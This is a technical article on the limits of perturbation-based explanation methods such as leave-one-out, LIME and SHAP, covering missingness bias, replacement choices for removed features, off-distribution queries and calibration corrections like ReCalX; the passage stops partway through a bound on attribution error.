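# Limits of Perturbation-Based Explanations for Complex Neural Networks

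## How a perturbation-based explanation is made

A perturbation-based explanation accounts for a single prediction of a machine-learning model by measuring how the output changes when parts of the input are removed or altered. The method runs the model on each altered version and converts the changes in output into importance scores, usually one per part. People use these scores to debug classifiers, to check whether a model relies on something it should ignore, and, more recently, to find out which passages of a prompt shaped a language model's response.

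An early example with neural networks is *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), in which Zeiler and Fergus tested whether an image classifier was locating the object in a photograph or just using the surroundings. They moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a dog with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. In a photograph of a car, the most active pattern detector in the network's fifth layer responded to lettering on the car, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel, so someone looking only at activity inside the network would have wrongly concluded that the lettering mattered most.

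Many later methods vary this procedure. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 published methods differ only in how they remove a feature, which model output they track, and how they summarise the results. These three choices are independent, and they combined them in new ways to build more than 60 further methods. Anyone designing a method must first decide what counts as a feature.

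### From an input to a table of outputs

**Choosing features.** Let $x$ be the input, divided into $d$ features. A feature is the unit that the method removes or keeps, such as a patch of pixels, a word, a token (the word fragment that language models work with), a sentence, or a column of a table. It need not be the unit the model computes with. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the method LIME, deliberately separates the two, because a network may take in three colour values per pixel but a person can only make sense of contiguous patches. The choice of features also limits what the explanation can express. The paper's example is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Patch scores cannot convey the reason for that label, because no patch is responsible for it.

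**Choosing a replacement.** A mask is a choice of which features $S$ to keep from the full set $D$. Most models cannot accept an input with missing features, so the others have to be replaced with zeros, a grey patch, the feature's average value, a special [MASK] token, values copied from other examples, or content from a generative model. With text, one can also delete the word, which leaves a different and often ungrammatical sentence.

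**Querying the model.** The model $m$ now runs on the masked input, and the method records one number. The rule that assigns a number to every kept set is the value function, $f(S)$. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, cover the common kinds of replacement with one formula:

$$f(S) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim q}\,[\,m(x_S, r)\,]$$

Here $x_S$ is the kept part of the input and $r$ is the replacement content, which is drawn from some distribution $q$. If $q$ always returns the same grey patch, computing $f(S)$ takes a single query. If $q$ draws from the data without regard to $x_S$, or draws only content that fits $x_S$, then $f(S)$ is an average over several queries. Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the same three options in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and warn that the options agree only when the features are statistically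 independent.

The choice of which output number to explain also matters. For a classifier, it is usually the probability of one class or its log-odds. Some methods instead use the loss against the correct label, so their scores describe what made the prediction more or less correct rather than what made the output high. The scale also affects the explanation. Two effects that add up exactly in log-odds generally do not add up in probability, so a model can look additive on one scale and show interactions between inputs on the other.

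**Summarising.** With $d$ features there are $2^d$ masks and so $2^d$ values of $f(S)$, which is too many to read for more than a handful of features. The last step reduces these values, in most methods to $d$ single-feature scores.

### Leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP

Leave-one-out, which the image literature calls occlusion, is the cheapest summary. It removes each feature once, on its own, and takes the drop:

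$$a_i = f(D) - f(D \setminus \{i\})$$

This requires one query per feature plus one for the intact input. It uses only the table entries for masks that are nearly full.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) samples masks much more widely. For each sample it picks at random how many features to keep and then which ones, and it queries the model on the result. It then fits a surrogate, a simple function that imitates the model's outputs on the masked inputs. In the standard version the surrogate is linear, with a base value $b_0$ and one coefficient $b_i$ per feature, and the fit minimises

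$$\sum_S \pi(S)\Big(f(S) - b_0 - \sum_{i \in S} b_i\Big)^2$$

subject to a cap on the number of non-zero coefficients, so that the explanation stays short. The weight $\pi(S)$ shrinks as the masked input gets further from the original, which is what makes the explanation "local". The coefficients are the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues showed what this can turn up with a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's top words for one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

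SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, takes its summary from cooperative game theory. The features are players, $f(S)$ is what a group of players earns together, and the Shapley value is a way of dividing the total. Start with every feature removed, put them back one at a time in some order, and note how much $f$ changes when feature $i$ arrives. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of that change over all possible orders:

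$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big)$$

The binomial term counts the sets of each size, so every size gets the same total weight. Much of SHAP's appeal comes from a uniqueness theorem. Shapley values are the only scores that add up to $f(D) - f(\varnothing)$, assign zero to a feature that never changes the output, treat interchangeable features alike, and add when two value functions add. But the theorem applies to a given value function. A different replacement changes $f$ and therefore the Shapley values, and the new values are also the only ones with these properties for the new $f$.

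The exact formula needs all $2^d$ masks, so in practice SHAP estimates it. The plain approach is to draw random orders. One order costs $d+1$ queries and yields one change per feature, and averaging over many orders converges on the Shapley values at the usual rate for random sampling: four times the orders for half the error. Lundberg and Lee's alternative, Kernel SHAP, is a regression like LIME's but with no cap on the coefficients and with the weights

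$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

When the linear fit uses these weights and includes every mask, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. With ten features, a mask that keeps one feature or nine has weight 0.1, while a mask that keeps five has weight 0.0014. The formula gives the empty and full masks infinite weight, so in practice the fit must match the model's output on both. Because the regression estimates all the scores jointly, it needs fewer queries than sampling each score separately for similar accuracy.

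LIME and Kernel SHAP differ mainly in their weights, and leave-one-out belongs to the same family. Covert and colleagues proved that an uncapped linear fit returns the leave-one-out scores if all the weight goes to masks that drop at most one feature. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) writes the calculation in matrix form. The scores are the product of a fixed matrix of weights and a column of the $2^d$ values of $f(S)$, so they depend on the model only through those values.

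### Why the methods are popular

These steps require only the ability to submit inputs and read outputs, whereas a method that uses gradients (the derivatives of the output with respect to the input) needs a differentiable model and access to its weights. The same perturbation code can therefore explain a tree ensemble, a neural network or a future model, and Ribeiro and colleagues explicitly designed LIME to be this general. On a 2016 laptop, LIME took under three seconds to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees using 5,000 samples, and about ten minutes to explain one from Google's Inception image network.

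Large language models have strengthened the argument for perturbation, because companies offer many of the best ones only through an API, a paid interface that accepts a prompt and returns text. In their survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) list input perturbation, gradients and attention weights as ways to attribute a language model's output to its input. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that gradients and attention weights are not available through an API.

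An API returns text, but $f(S)$ has to be a number. The text also varies between runs of the same prompt, so a different response after a word is changed may be due to chance. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, deal with this by sampling many responses to the original prompt and many to a version with one token replaced by a near-synonym. They test whether responses differ more between the two batches than within each batch. This is statistically sound, but it multiplies the number of queries, and every query costs money.

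*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) reduces the cost in another way. It queries the closed model once, keeps the response fixed, and uses a small open model to compute how likely that response is under each masked prompt. It then fits a LIME-style surrogate to those likelihoods. On HotpotQA questions with 9 to 11 sentences of context, the top-scoring sentences matched the supporting facts marked by human annotators with a mean F1 score (a measure of overlap from 0 to 1) of 0.46, compared with 0.27 for leave-one-out. This comparison is somewhat biased toward RoPE-LIME because the paper reports the best of several sampling settings for each group of questions. A more basic limitation is that all the masked queries go to the small model, so the scores describe that model's sensitivities, which the closed model may not share.

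### An example in which everything works

For example, a classifier's input might have two features, A and B. The probability of the class is 0 with both features removed, 0.4 with only A present, 0.2 with only B present, and 0.6 with both present. The table gives these values and the weight of each in A's score.

| Features kept | $f(S)$ | Weight in A's leave-one-out score | Weight in A's Shapley value |
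|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| A | 0.4 | 0 | +½ |
| B | 0.2 | −1 | −½ |
| A and B | 0.6 | +1 | +½ |

Leave-one-out gives A a score of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and B a score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which A and B can be added. A adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 if it comes second, so its average is 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.2 for B. An uncapped linear fit finds a base value of 0 and coefficients of 0.4 and 0.2 whatever the weights, because a linear function passes through all four points. The scores are therefore enough to work out every value of $f(S)$.

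Three common measures of explanation quality are easy to obtain here. Two come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of language-processing models, and both concern the part of the input that an explanation marks as important.

- **Sufficiency** asks whether the kept part preserves the prediction. *ERASER* measures it as the original output minus the output on that part alone, so a low value is good. For A it is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.
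- **Comprehensiveness** asks whether removing the part destroys the prediction. It is the original output minus the output on what is left, and a high value is good. For A it is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.
- **Surrogate R²** is the share of the variation in $f(S)$ across masks that the surrogate reproduces. In the example it is 1, the maximum.

The example worked because the model's outputs on masked inputs were meaningful and the effects of the features added up. Suppose now that the grey patch in A's place itself nudges the classifier towards the class when B is present, so that $f(B)$ is 0.3 instead of 0.2. Researchers call a systematic shift of this kind missingness bias. A carries as much information as before, but its leave-one-out score falls to 0.3 and its Shapley value to 0.35. The R² of an equally weighted linear fit is still 0.99. A good fit is evidence that the effects roughly add, but it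 is little evidence that the outputs were meaningful. When features matter in combination (an interaction), their effects do not add, and two scores can no longer represent the four values, even if the outputs are meaningful.

### What "highly complex" means

Complexity here is not just a matter of parameter count. Three properties of large neural networks put the two conditions under strain.

Complex neural networks take inputs with many features. An image cut into a 14-by-14 grid has 196 patches and about $10^{59}$ possible masks, and a long prompt has thousands of tokens. A LIME run with 5,000 samples therefore tests only a tiny fraction of the possible masks, and its scores depend on the surrogate being accurate for the rest.

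Complex neural networks are strongly nonlinear, so the effect of one feature can depend heavily on which others are present. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged from the start that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the input being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring the surrogate's fit on the sampled masks and showing it to the user, which amounts to reporting R² with every explanation.

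A neural network's training data cover only a small part of the space of possible inputs. A network trained on ordinary photographs has not learned from pictures with half their patches painted grey, but it still returns a probability for each of them. Most masked inputs are off-distribution, meaning they are unlike anything in the training data, and Decker and colleagues note that models often give invalid outputs on them. The full mask, which leaves the original input unchanged, is the only one sure to give an ordinary input, and every score compares that input with others that may be off-distribution.

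## What replaces a removed feature, and how models react

A removed feature has to be replaced because most models need a value for every feature. A convolutional network, the standard image classifier of the 2010s, slides small filters over a full grid of pixels, and each filter needs a number at every position it covers. Most models for tabular data likewise need a value in every column. Ideally, the replacement would be neutral to the model.

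### The usual replacements

For images, the most common replacement is black. The reasoning is that inputs near zero add little to the sums inside a simple model. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, object that black is still an arbitrary choice if the network adds its own constants, as most do, or if only part of the image is blacked out. Black can also be ordinary content. Brain scans already contain black areas, so a black patch may remove nothing in one place and look like healthy background in another.

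Painting the patch in the average colour of the dataset avoids the extreme value but still leaves a flat square with sharp edges. Random noise adds a texture that no photograph has. Blur is gentler, but it does not remove everything. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what whole photographs showed after blurring them heavily. A model that recognises an object by its coarse shape and colour may barely react to a blurred patch, in which case the patch will get too low a score.

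Parts of a text can actually be deleted, because language models accept inputs of any length up to a limit. But deleting "not" from "not good" gives a fluent phrase with the opposite meaning. Deletion also shifts the position of every later token and can require the text to be tokenized again, which is why *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids it. According to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), many implementations replace the removed text with a fixed token to keep the length stable, and results from different replacements are not comparable.

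That fixed token may be [MASK], if the model has one, or the padding token that software uses to bring short texts up to a common length. Another option is to zero the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, although no real word has an all-zero embedding. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which tests a new gradient-based method by removing tokens, zeroes the embeddings and then repeats the benchmark with padding tokens. The method kept its ranking against competitors on LLaMA and Qwen models. The paper avoids start-of-text and end-of-text markers as fillers because they can act as attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention whatever the text is about. But Qwen's padding token is also its end-of-text marker, so the repeated benchmark did not fully avoid this problem for Qwen.

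Editing the attention mask comes closest to removing a token without putting anything in its place. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, each token gathers information from other tokens through a weighted average. The edit sets the removed token's weight to zero and rescales the other weights to sum to one, leaving the positions of the remaining tokens unchanged. But the edit has to cover every place where the token had an influence. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures how one step of a model's written reasoning affects a later one by cutting the attention between them. The steps in between still carry information from the earlier step, and the paper ignores this indirect effect as an approximation.

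Some current experiments use more than one kind of replacement. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, alters image patches in pixel space and replaces question words with padding tokens. One of its tests ranks patches and words in a single list, so the change in output at each step depends partly on which replacement the feature received.

### Mazes and crossword puzzles

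Jain and colleagues named missingness bias and ran the founding study of it. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million parameters, with ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a token that carries its position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so one can drop the tokens for the removed patches. They removed patches of 16×16 pixels from 10,000 photographs in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, blacking them out for the ResNet and dropping their tokens for the ViT.

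When half of each image was blacked out at random, the ResNet mostly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. The network was classifying the mask, since black squares scattered over a picture look a bit like a crossword. The ViT's predictions stayed spread over the classes about as evenly as before masking.

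A changed prediction could also come from the loss of information, so Jain and colleagues repeated the removal, starting with the patches that a gradient-based map ranked least relevant. The ResNet's predictions still changed quickly. They also measured how closely each new prediction was related to the old one in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's new predictions were largely irrelevant to the picture, while the ViT's tended to be related classes, such as a sea slug for the flatworm.

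The effect also appeared when removed areas were filled with the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image or random pixels instead of black. It also appeared in ResNet-18, Inception-v3, VGG-16 and a ResNet trained to resist adversarial attacks. Blur and very large patches reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

To see how this affects explanations, Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the same images with eight replacement colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they measured the overlap between the top-scoring patches. For the ResNet, the overlap was barely greater than between random rankings. The replacement colour largely determined which patches scored highest, even though it is a setting of the explanation software and has nothing to do with why the network labelled the original photograph as it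 did.

Dropping tokens leaves no colour to choose, so the ViT's explanations were bound to agree perfectly, and their agreement is no evidence that they were right. A second, more informative experiment measured how many predictions changed when the top-ranked patches were removed. It compared four rankings: LIME on the model itself, LIME on the same architecture trained from a different random seed, LIME on the other architecture, and a random order. For the ResNet, all four changed predictions at about the same rate. For the ViT, its own LIME ranking changed the most predictions and the ranking from the ViT trained with a different seed came second, while the ResNet's ranking and the random one changed few. The ViT's scores therefore did contain information about that particular model. However, the test removed patches in the same way LIME had, so it could not expose an error common to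 both.

### Measuring the bias

Jain and colleagues tracked the entropy of the predicted classes, which falls as predictions crowd into fewer of them. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, use a more general measure. Let $p_c$ be the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ the share of masked inputs. Missingness bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

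$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

If a classifier splits clean scans 50/50 between "healthy" and "tumour" but splits the masked versions 90/10, the bias is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The bias is zero when the two splits are identical. With two equally common classes, its maximum is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which the model reaches when it puts every masked input in one class. If the clean predictions are spread evenly over $K$ classes, as they roughly are on ImageNet, the bias equals $\ln K$ minus the entropy of $q$, so the two papers measure nearly the same thing.

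The measure can miss errors because it compares only label totals. A model that swapped "healthy" and "tumour" on every masked scan would score zero on a balanced dataset. The measure can also register a bias where none exists. Suppose a model correctly labels 60% of clean scans healthy, and the mask then hides everything. The best guess for every scan is now "healthy", and a model that makes this guess gets a bias of $\ln(1/0.6) \approx 0.51$. Averaging the predicted probabilities instead of counting labels would avoid this, since a model that handled missing information perfectly would still average 60% healthy. With the published measure, the practical safeguard is to compare the model with one trained to handle the same masks.

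### The transformer is not a cure

Jain and colleagues changed both the architecture and the replacement in their main comparison, but tested them separately in an additional experiment. A ViT given blacked-out patches showed much less bias than the ResNet, and dropping the tokens instead reduced the bias further. Both changes therefore contributed to the reduction in bias on ImageNet.

Transformers can still fail badly on masked images. Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT to detect tumours in brain scans. It classified a complete scan correctly, and did so again when only part of the relevant region was left. When they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible, the prediction changed to "healthy". Across many scans, the errors also tended towards "healthy", even when the masks spared the central patches, where a tumour was most likely. A perturbation-based explanation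 of this model would treat the irrelevant patches as evidence for the tumour diagnosis.

The contrast with ImageNet suggests dropping the tokens instead, and the same study tried an attention mask, which is equivalent. The table gives missingness bias averaged over a range of masking rates, from the results in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. The image models are ViTs, and Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B answered the two sets of medical exam questions. The fixed placeholder is a black patch for images and the made-up word "UNKWORDS" for text. The alternative is the mean pixel value for images and deletion for text.

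| Data | Fixed placeholder | Mean pixel or deletion | Attention mask | Model retrained on masked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.140 | 0.0007 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.150 | 0.027 |
| Breast tissue images | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.154 | 0.022 |
| MedQA questions | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.027 | 0.170 |
| MedMCQA questions | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.140 | 0.152 |

On brain scans the attention mask was slightly worse than black patches, and on the other two image sets it was only slightly better. No simple replacement was reliably best. Retraining nearly eliminated the bias in all three image models, so the loss of information cannot have forced their predictions to shift. (Sridhar and colleagues' own remedy corrects the model's outputs and leaves the model itself alone.)

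The result was similar for tabular data. XGBoost, a tree-based model, accepts missing values directly, but this helps little if the model saw none in training. Using this option raised the bias from 0.102 to 0.213 on a breast cancer dataset and from 0.106 to 0.285 on a dataset of fetal heart recordings, though it lowered the bias somewhat on a third dataset.

*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) removed random patches from photographs and bone X-rays by masking attention, zeroing pixels, zeroing embeddings or substituting patches from other images, and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved from those for the full image. With less than 25% of the patches missing, the predictions changed little under most methods. Beyond that, they drifted under every method unless the model had been fine-tuned on masked images. After fine-tuning, masking attention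 and zeroing pixels worked about equally well, and better than the other methods.

This conflicts with Jain and colleagues' conclusion that vision transformers need no retraining, probably partly because the two papers measured different things. Jain and colleagues mostly counted changed labels, and a probability can fall from 0.95 to 0.6 without changing the label. LIME and SHAP use the model's numerical outputs, so the stricter measure is the relevant one for them. The 25% mark matters less for leave-one-out, which removes only one of 196 patches, than for the Shapley value, which gives equal weight to every number of missing patches. About three quarters of the Shapley value's weight therefore falls on images missing more than a quarter of their patches.

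### Why an off-distribution query matters

One reply to these concerns is that a trained model is a fixed function, so if a black patch changes its output, an explanation that reports the change is accurate. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, apply this reasoning to the usual complaint that one cannot tell whether a drop in performance comes from lost information or from the strangeness of the input. They argue that for a single trained model there is no such distinction, because asking what the model would have done if the masked input had been familiar means asking about a different model with different training data.

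Their own objection concerns how readers interpret explanations. They suggest that people expect importance scores to reflect how the model has learned to treat features as evidence for or against a decision. The training data largely determine the model's output on familiar inputs but constrain it much less on inputs unlike any in training. The output then depends more on the random seed (which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples) and on the model's prior, the tendencies built in by its design and training settings. As a result, the scores contain information that readers did not expect and cannot recognise. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term they take from earlier work by Jacovi and Goldberg.

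Their example is a BERT model (an early transformer for language) trained on a sentiment dictionary to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, one replaces the word with [MASK]. Since the input has only one word, every masked input is identical, and every explanation depends on the model's output for a lone [MASK]. That token never occurred in the dictionary, so the model did not learn from the sentiment data how to classify it.

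Suppose two training runs produce models that agree on every word in the dictionary, and both give "pleasant" a 0.95 probability of being positive. For a lone [MASK], the first model happens to output 0.90 and the second 0.20. The leave-one-out score of "pleasant" is then 0.05 for the first model and 0.75 for the second. Both scores correctly describe what the models do when the word is replaced, but the difference between them has nothing to do with what either model learned about "pleasant".

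How convincing this objection is depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to know how a classifier will behave when dirt covers part of the camera lens needs the off-distribution output, including seed effects. The objection also rests on a claim about readers' expectations that Hase and colleagues only suggest, and they accept that different groups will read the scores differently. Seeds affect predictions on ordinary inputs too, so the line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not sharp. Still, the objection holds for most users of LIME or SHAP, because they want to know which evidence in a given input the model relied on.

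### Comparing replacements and training on masked text

Hase and colleagues then tested which replacements language models handle best. They trained BERT and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT with improved training) from ten random seeds each on two tasks. In SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in SST-2, it judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive. The researchers removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Every replacement method removed the same tokens, so the researchers attributed differences in accuracy to the replacement.

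Attention masking and the [MASK] token performed best. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model and task. Zeroed embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than [MASK] for BERT on SST-2, and deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than attention masking for RoBERTa on the same task. The most natural-looking method averages the model's predictions over words that a language model proposes for the gap, but it was often the worst and was regularly more than 10 points behind the best. One possible reason is that plausible words can be evidence for the wrong label. Accuracy is only a proxy for how familiar an input is, and it would favour a replacement that leaked some of the removed information, as blur does in images.

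Their remedy is to train the model on masked inputs as well as intact ones. Each example appears twice in its batch, once intact and once with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens kept, with the same label. On SNLI, this raised BERT's accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between replacements, although attention masking still beat zeroed embeddings by 2.2 points when 80% of the tokens were removed. Accuracy on normal inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

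That is a small burden for someone who is about to train a model anyway. For a model already in use, retraining creates a second model, and explanations of the second may not hold for the first. Users of a model behind an API usually cannot retrain it. Hase and colleagues also concede that they cannot guarantee the training removes all influence of the seed and the prior.

### Do language models already know what a gap is?

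Language models seem the best candidates for an exception to the argument. BERT already knows the [MASK] token from pretraining, where it learned language by predicting 15% of the tokens in a text. *BERT* (2018) replaces 80% of those tokens with [MASK] and 10% with random words, and leaves 10% unchanged. This mixture is meant to reduce the mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning, the later stage in which the model learns a specific task and never sees [MASK]. *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (2022) found that the mixture did slightly worse than using only [MASK] on nearly every task, since fine-tuning adapts the model to complete sentences anyway.

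That adaptation may weaken the model's ability to handle gaps. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa normally on 16 classification datasets and then replaced every token with the mask token. This left only the text's length, so a model that handled masking properly would do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. The fine-tuned models generally did worse. A statistical test of the network's internal activations also flagged the masked inputs as off-distribution. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, was an exception, possibly because its training set (about 7,500 examples) was too small for fine-tuning to completely erase the model's ability to handle the mask token.

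One plausible cause is that pretraining hides around 15% of the tokens, whereas explanations may hide nearly all of them. Another is that pretraining teaches the model which word belongs in a gap, but not which sentiment or diagnosis to predict when words are missing. Madsen and colleagues fixed the problem much as Hase and colleagues had, by masking tokens in half the examples of each training batch, at rates drawn evenly between 0% and 100%. Accuracy on unmasked text did not fall, but training took up to about twice as many passes over the data, and the larger RoBERTa sometimes failed to converge on two synthetic datasets.

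Most current language models predict the next token and were never trained on [MASK]. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) still replaces words with a mask token in such models, turning "He is a green hand" into "He is a [MASK] hand", and states that this introduces no out-of-distribution artifacts. The RoBERTa results make that claim hard to accept as a general rule, because RoBERTa was trained on its mask token and still lost the ability to handle it.

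A better case for the exception is that these models were trained on enormous amounts of damaged text, including typing errors, truncated pages and documents with words blacked out. The prompt for an instruction-tuned model can also explain what a gap means. The prompts in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) state that words may be missing and marked [REDACTED], and they allow "unknown" as an answer. The model then has a sensible way to respond to missing evidence, unlike an image classifier that tends to label masked images as crosswords. But these instructions also change the prompt, so the explanation describes how the model answers when told to expect redactions.

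The Llama results in the table above partly test this. Replacing words in exam questions with "UNKWORDS" or deleting them still shifted the model's answers markedly, despite its very broad training. The attention mask cut the bias from 0.161 to 0.027 on one set of questions but only from 0.189 to 0.140 on the other. Fine-tuning on masked questions, which worked well for images, made almost no difference on the first set and only a modest one on the second. Hase and colleagues' argument is therefore weaker for large language models than for image classifiers, because some kinds of gap resemble text the models have seen. However, broad pretraining does not make every replacement safe.

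## Correcting a model's outputs on perturbed inputs

Two methods, ReCalX (Decker et al., NeurIPS 2025) and MCal (Sridhar et al., ICLR 2026), correct a model's outputs on masked inputs without retraining the model. Both adjust the logits, the raw class scores that a classifier converts into probabilities, but they target different errors.

### ReCalX: a temperature for each level of masking

ReCalX corrects a model's confidence. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 99% of the pictures it labels "bee" with 99% confidence should show bees. Calibration is a property of many predictions, so it can't be checked on a single one. Neural networks are often miscalibrated, especially on inputs unlike their training data, and an explanation computed from differences between probabilities inherits the error.

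The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides every logit $z_k$ by the same positive number $T$ before the conversion:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the favoured class has a probability of $e^2/(e^2+1) = 0.88$ at a temperature of 1 and $e/(e+1) = 0.73$ at a temperature of 2. Temperatures above 1 make the model less confident and those below 1 make it more confident, without changing the order of the classes.

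Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022), in *Calibrate to Interpret*, had already linked temperature to explanation quality. They explained two image classifiers at several fixed temperatures with Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for an informative mask, and then tested the explanations by deleting the top-ranked parts of each image. The explanations did best at the temperature that calibrated the model. But Scafarto et al. calibrated the models on ordinary images, whereas an explanation method mostly queries a model on masked ones.

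ReCalX therefore sorts masks into ten bins by the share of features they replace and fits a separate temperature for each bin. For each bin, Decker and colleagues took 200 labelled examples, applied 10 random masks to each, and chose the temperature that minimised the cross-entropy loss (the average of $-\ln$ of the probability given to the true class). When LIME or SHAP later queries the model, the software looks up the temperature for the mask's bin, which takes milliseconds.

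The tests of ReCalX used ImageNet photographs, with masked regions replaced by black pixels. The table gives the largest calibration error at any level of masking, measured on at least 5,000 new images. The error is a KL divergence between the predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies, so zero means perfect calibration. SigLIP classifies images by matching them with text labels.

| Model | Uncorrected | One temperature, fitted on intact images | ReCalX |
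|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

A single temperature made the ViT worse. It also raised the maximum error in seven of eight tests on tabular data. These tests paired two kinds of network with four datasets and replaced removed values with column averages. The single temperature probably did harm because some networks are slightly underconfident on intact inputs. Their fitted temperature is then below 1, which makes them even more overconfident on masked inputs. ReCalX reduced the maximum error in all eight tests, by at least 75% in six and by only 7% in one. The error usually grew with masking, but ResNet50's was highest when little of the image was missing, so no simple rule could replace the fitted temperatures.

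### How miscalibration distorts importance

Decker and colleagues also give a formula for how calibration affects the importance of a set of features $S$ across a whole dataset. Let $m_S$ be the model's class probabilities when only $S$ is kept, and $Y$ the true class. The predictive power $v(S)$ is the amount by which the average cross-entropy loss falls when the model gets $S$ instead of an input with everything replaced. It splits into three parts:

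$$v(S) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, m_\varnothing)}_{\text{baseline bias}} + \underbrace{I(m_S; Y)}_{\text{information}} - \underbrace{CE(m_S)}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

The baseline bias compares the model's output for a fully replaced input with the real class frequencies $P_Y$. If classes are balanced but the model gives a blank scan a 90% probability of being healthy, the starting loss is too high, and any features will seem to help more than they do. The information term is the mutual information between the model's output and the true class, which measures how much the output reduces uncertainty about the class. The calibration error is the penalty for incorrect confidence. A model that is calibrated at every level of masking has neither baseline bias nor calibration error, so its predictive power equals the mutual information.

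For example, suppose two classes are equally common and the model outputs 50/50 when everything is hidden. With $S$ kept, it is always 95% confident, picks each class equally often and is right 70% of the time. The information is 0.08 nats and the calibration error is 0.32, so the predictive power is −0.24, which is worse than hiding everything even though $S$ allows 70% accuracy. Dividing the logits by about 3.5 lowers the confidence to 70% and raises the predictive power to 0.08.

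The formula also shows what happens when one more feature $i$ is added. The baseline bias cancels, which leaves

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = \text{information gained} + \text{fall in calibration error}$$

A feature that reveals nothing new about the class can therefore still get credit, because restoring it makes the input more familiar and the model less overconfident. Shapley values average the changes in loss from restoring a feature, so a global SHAP analysis of the loss includes this spurious credit.

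LIME and SHAP usually explain single predictions, for which Decker and colleagues offer a bound. Let $\phi$ be the scores for one input and $\phi^*$ the scores the model would get if it were perfectly calibrated under every mask. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\|\phi - \phi^*\|^2 \le 2\,CE_{\max} + \sqrt{8\ln(1/\delta)}$$

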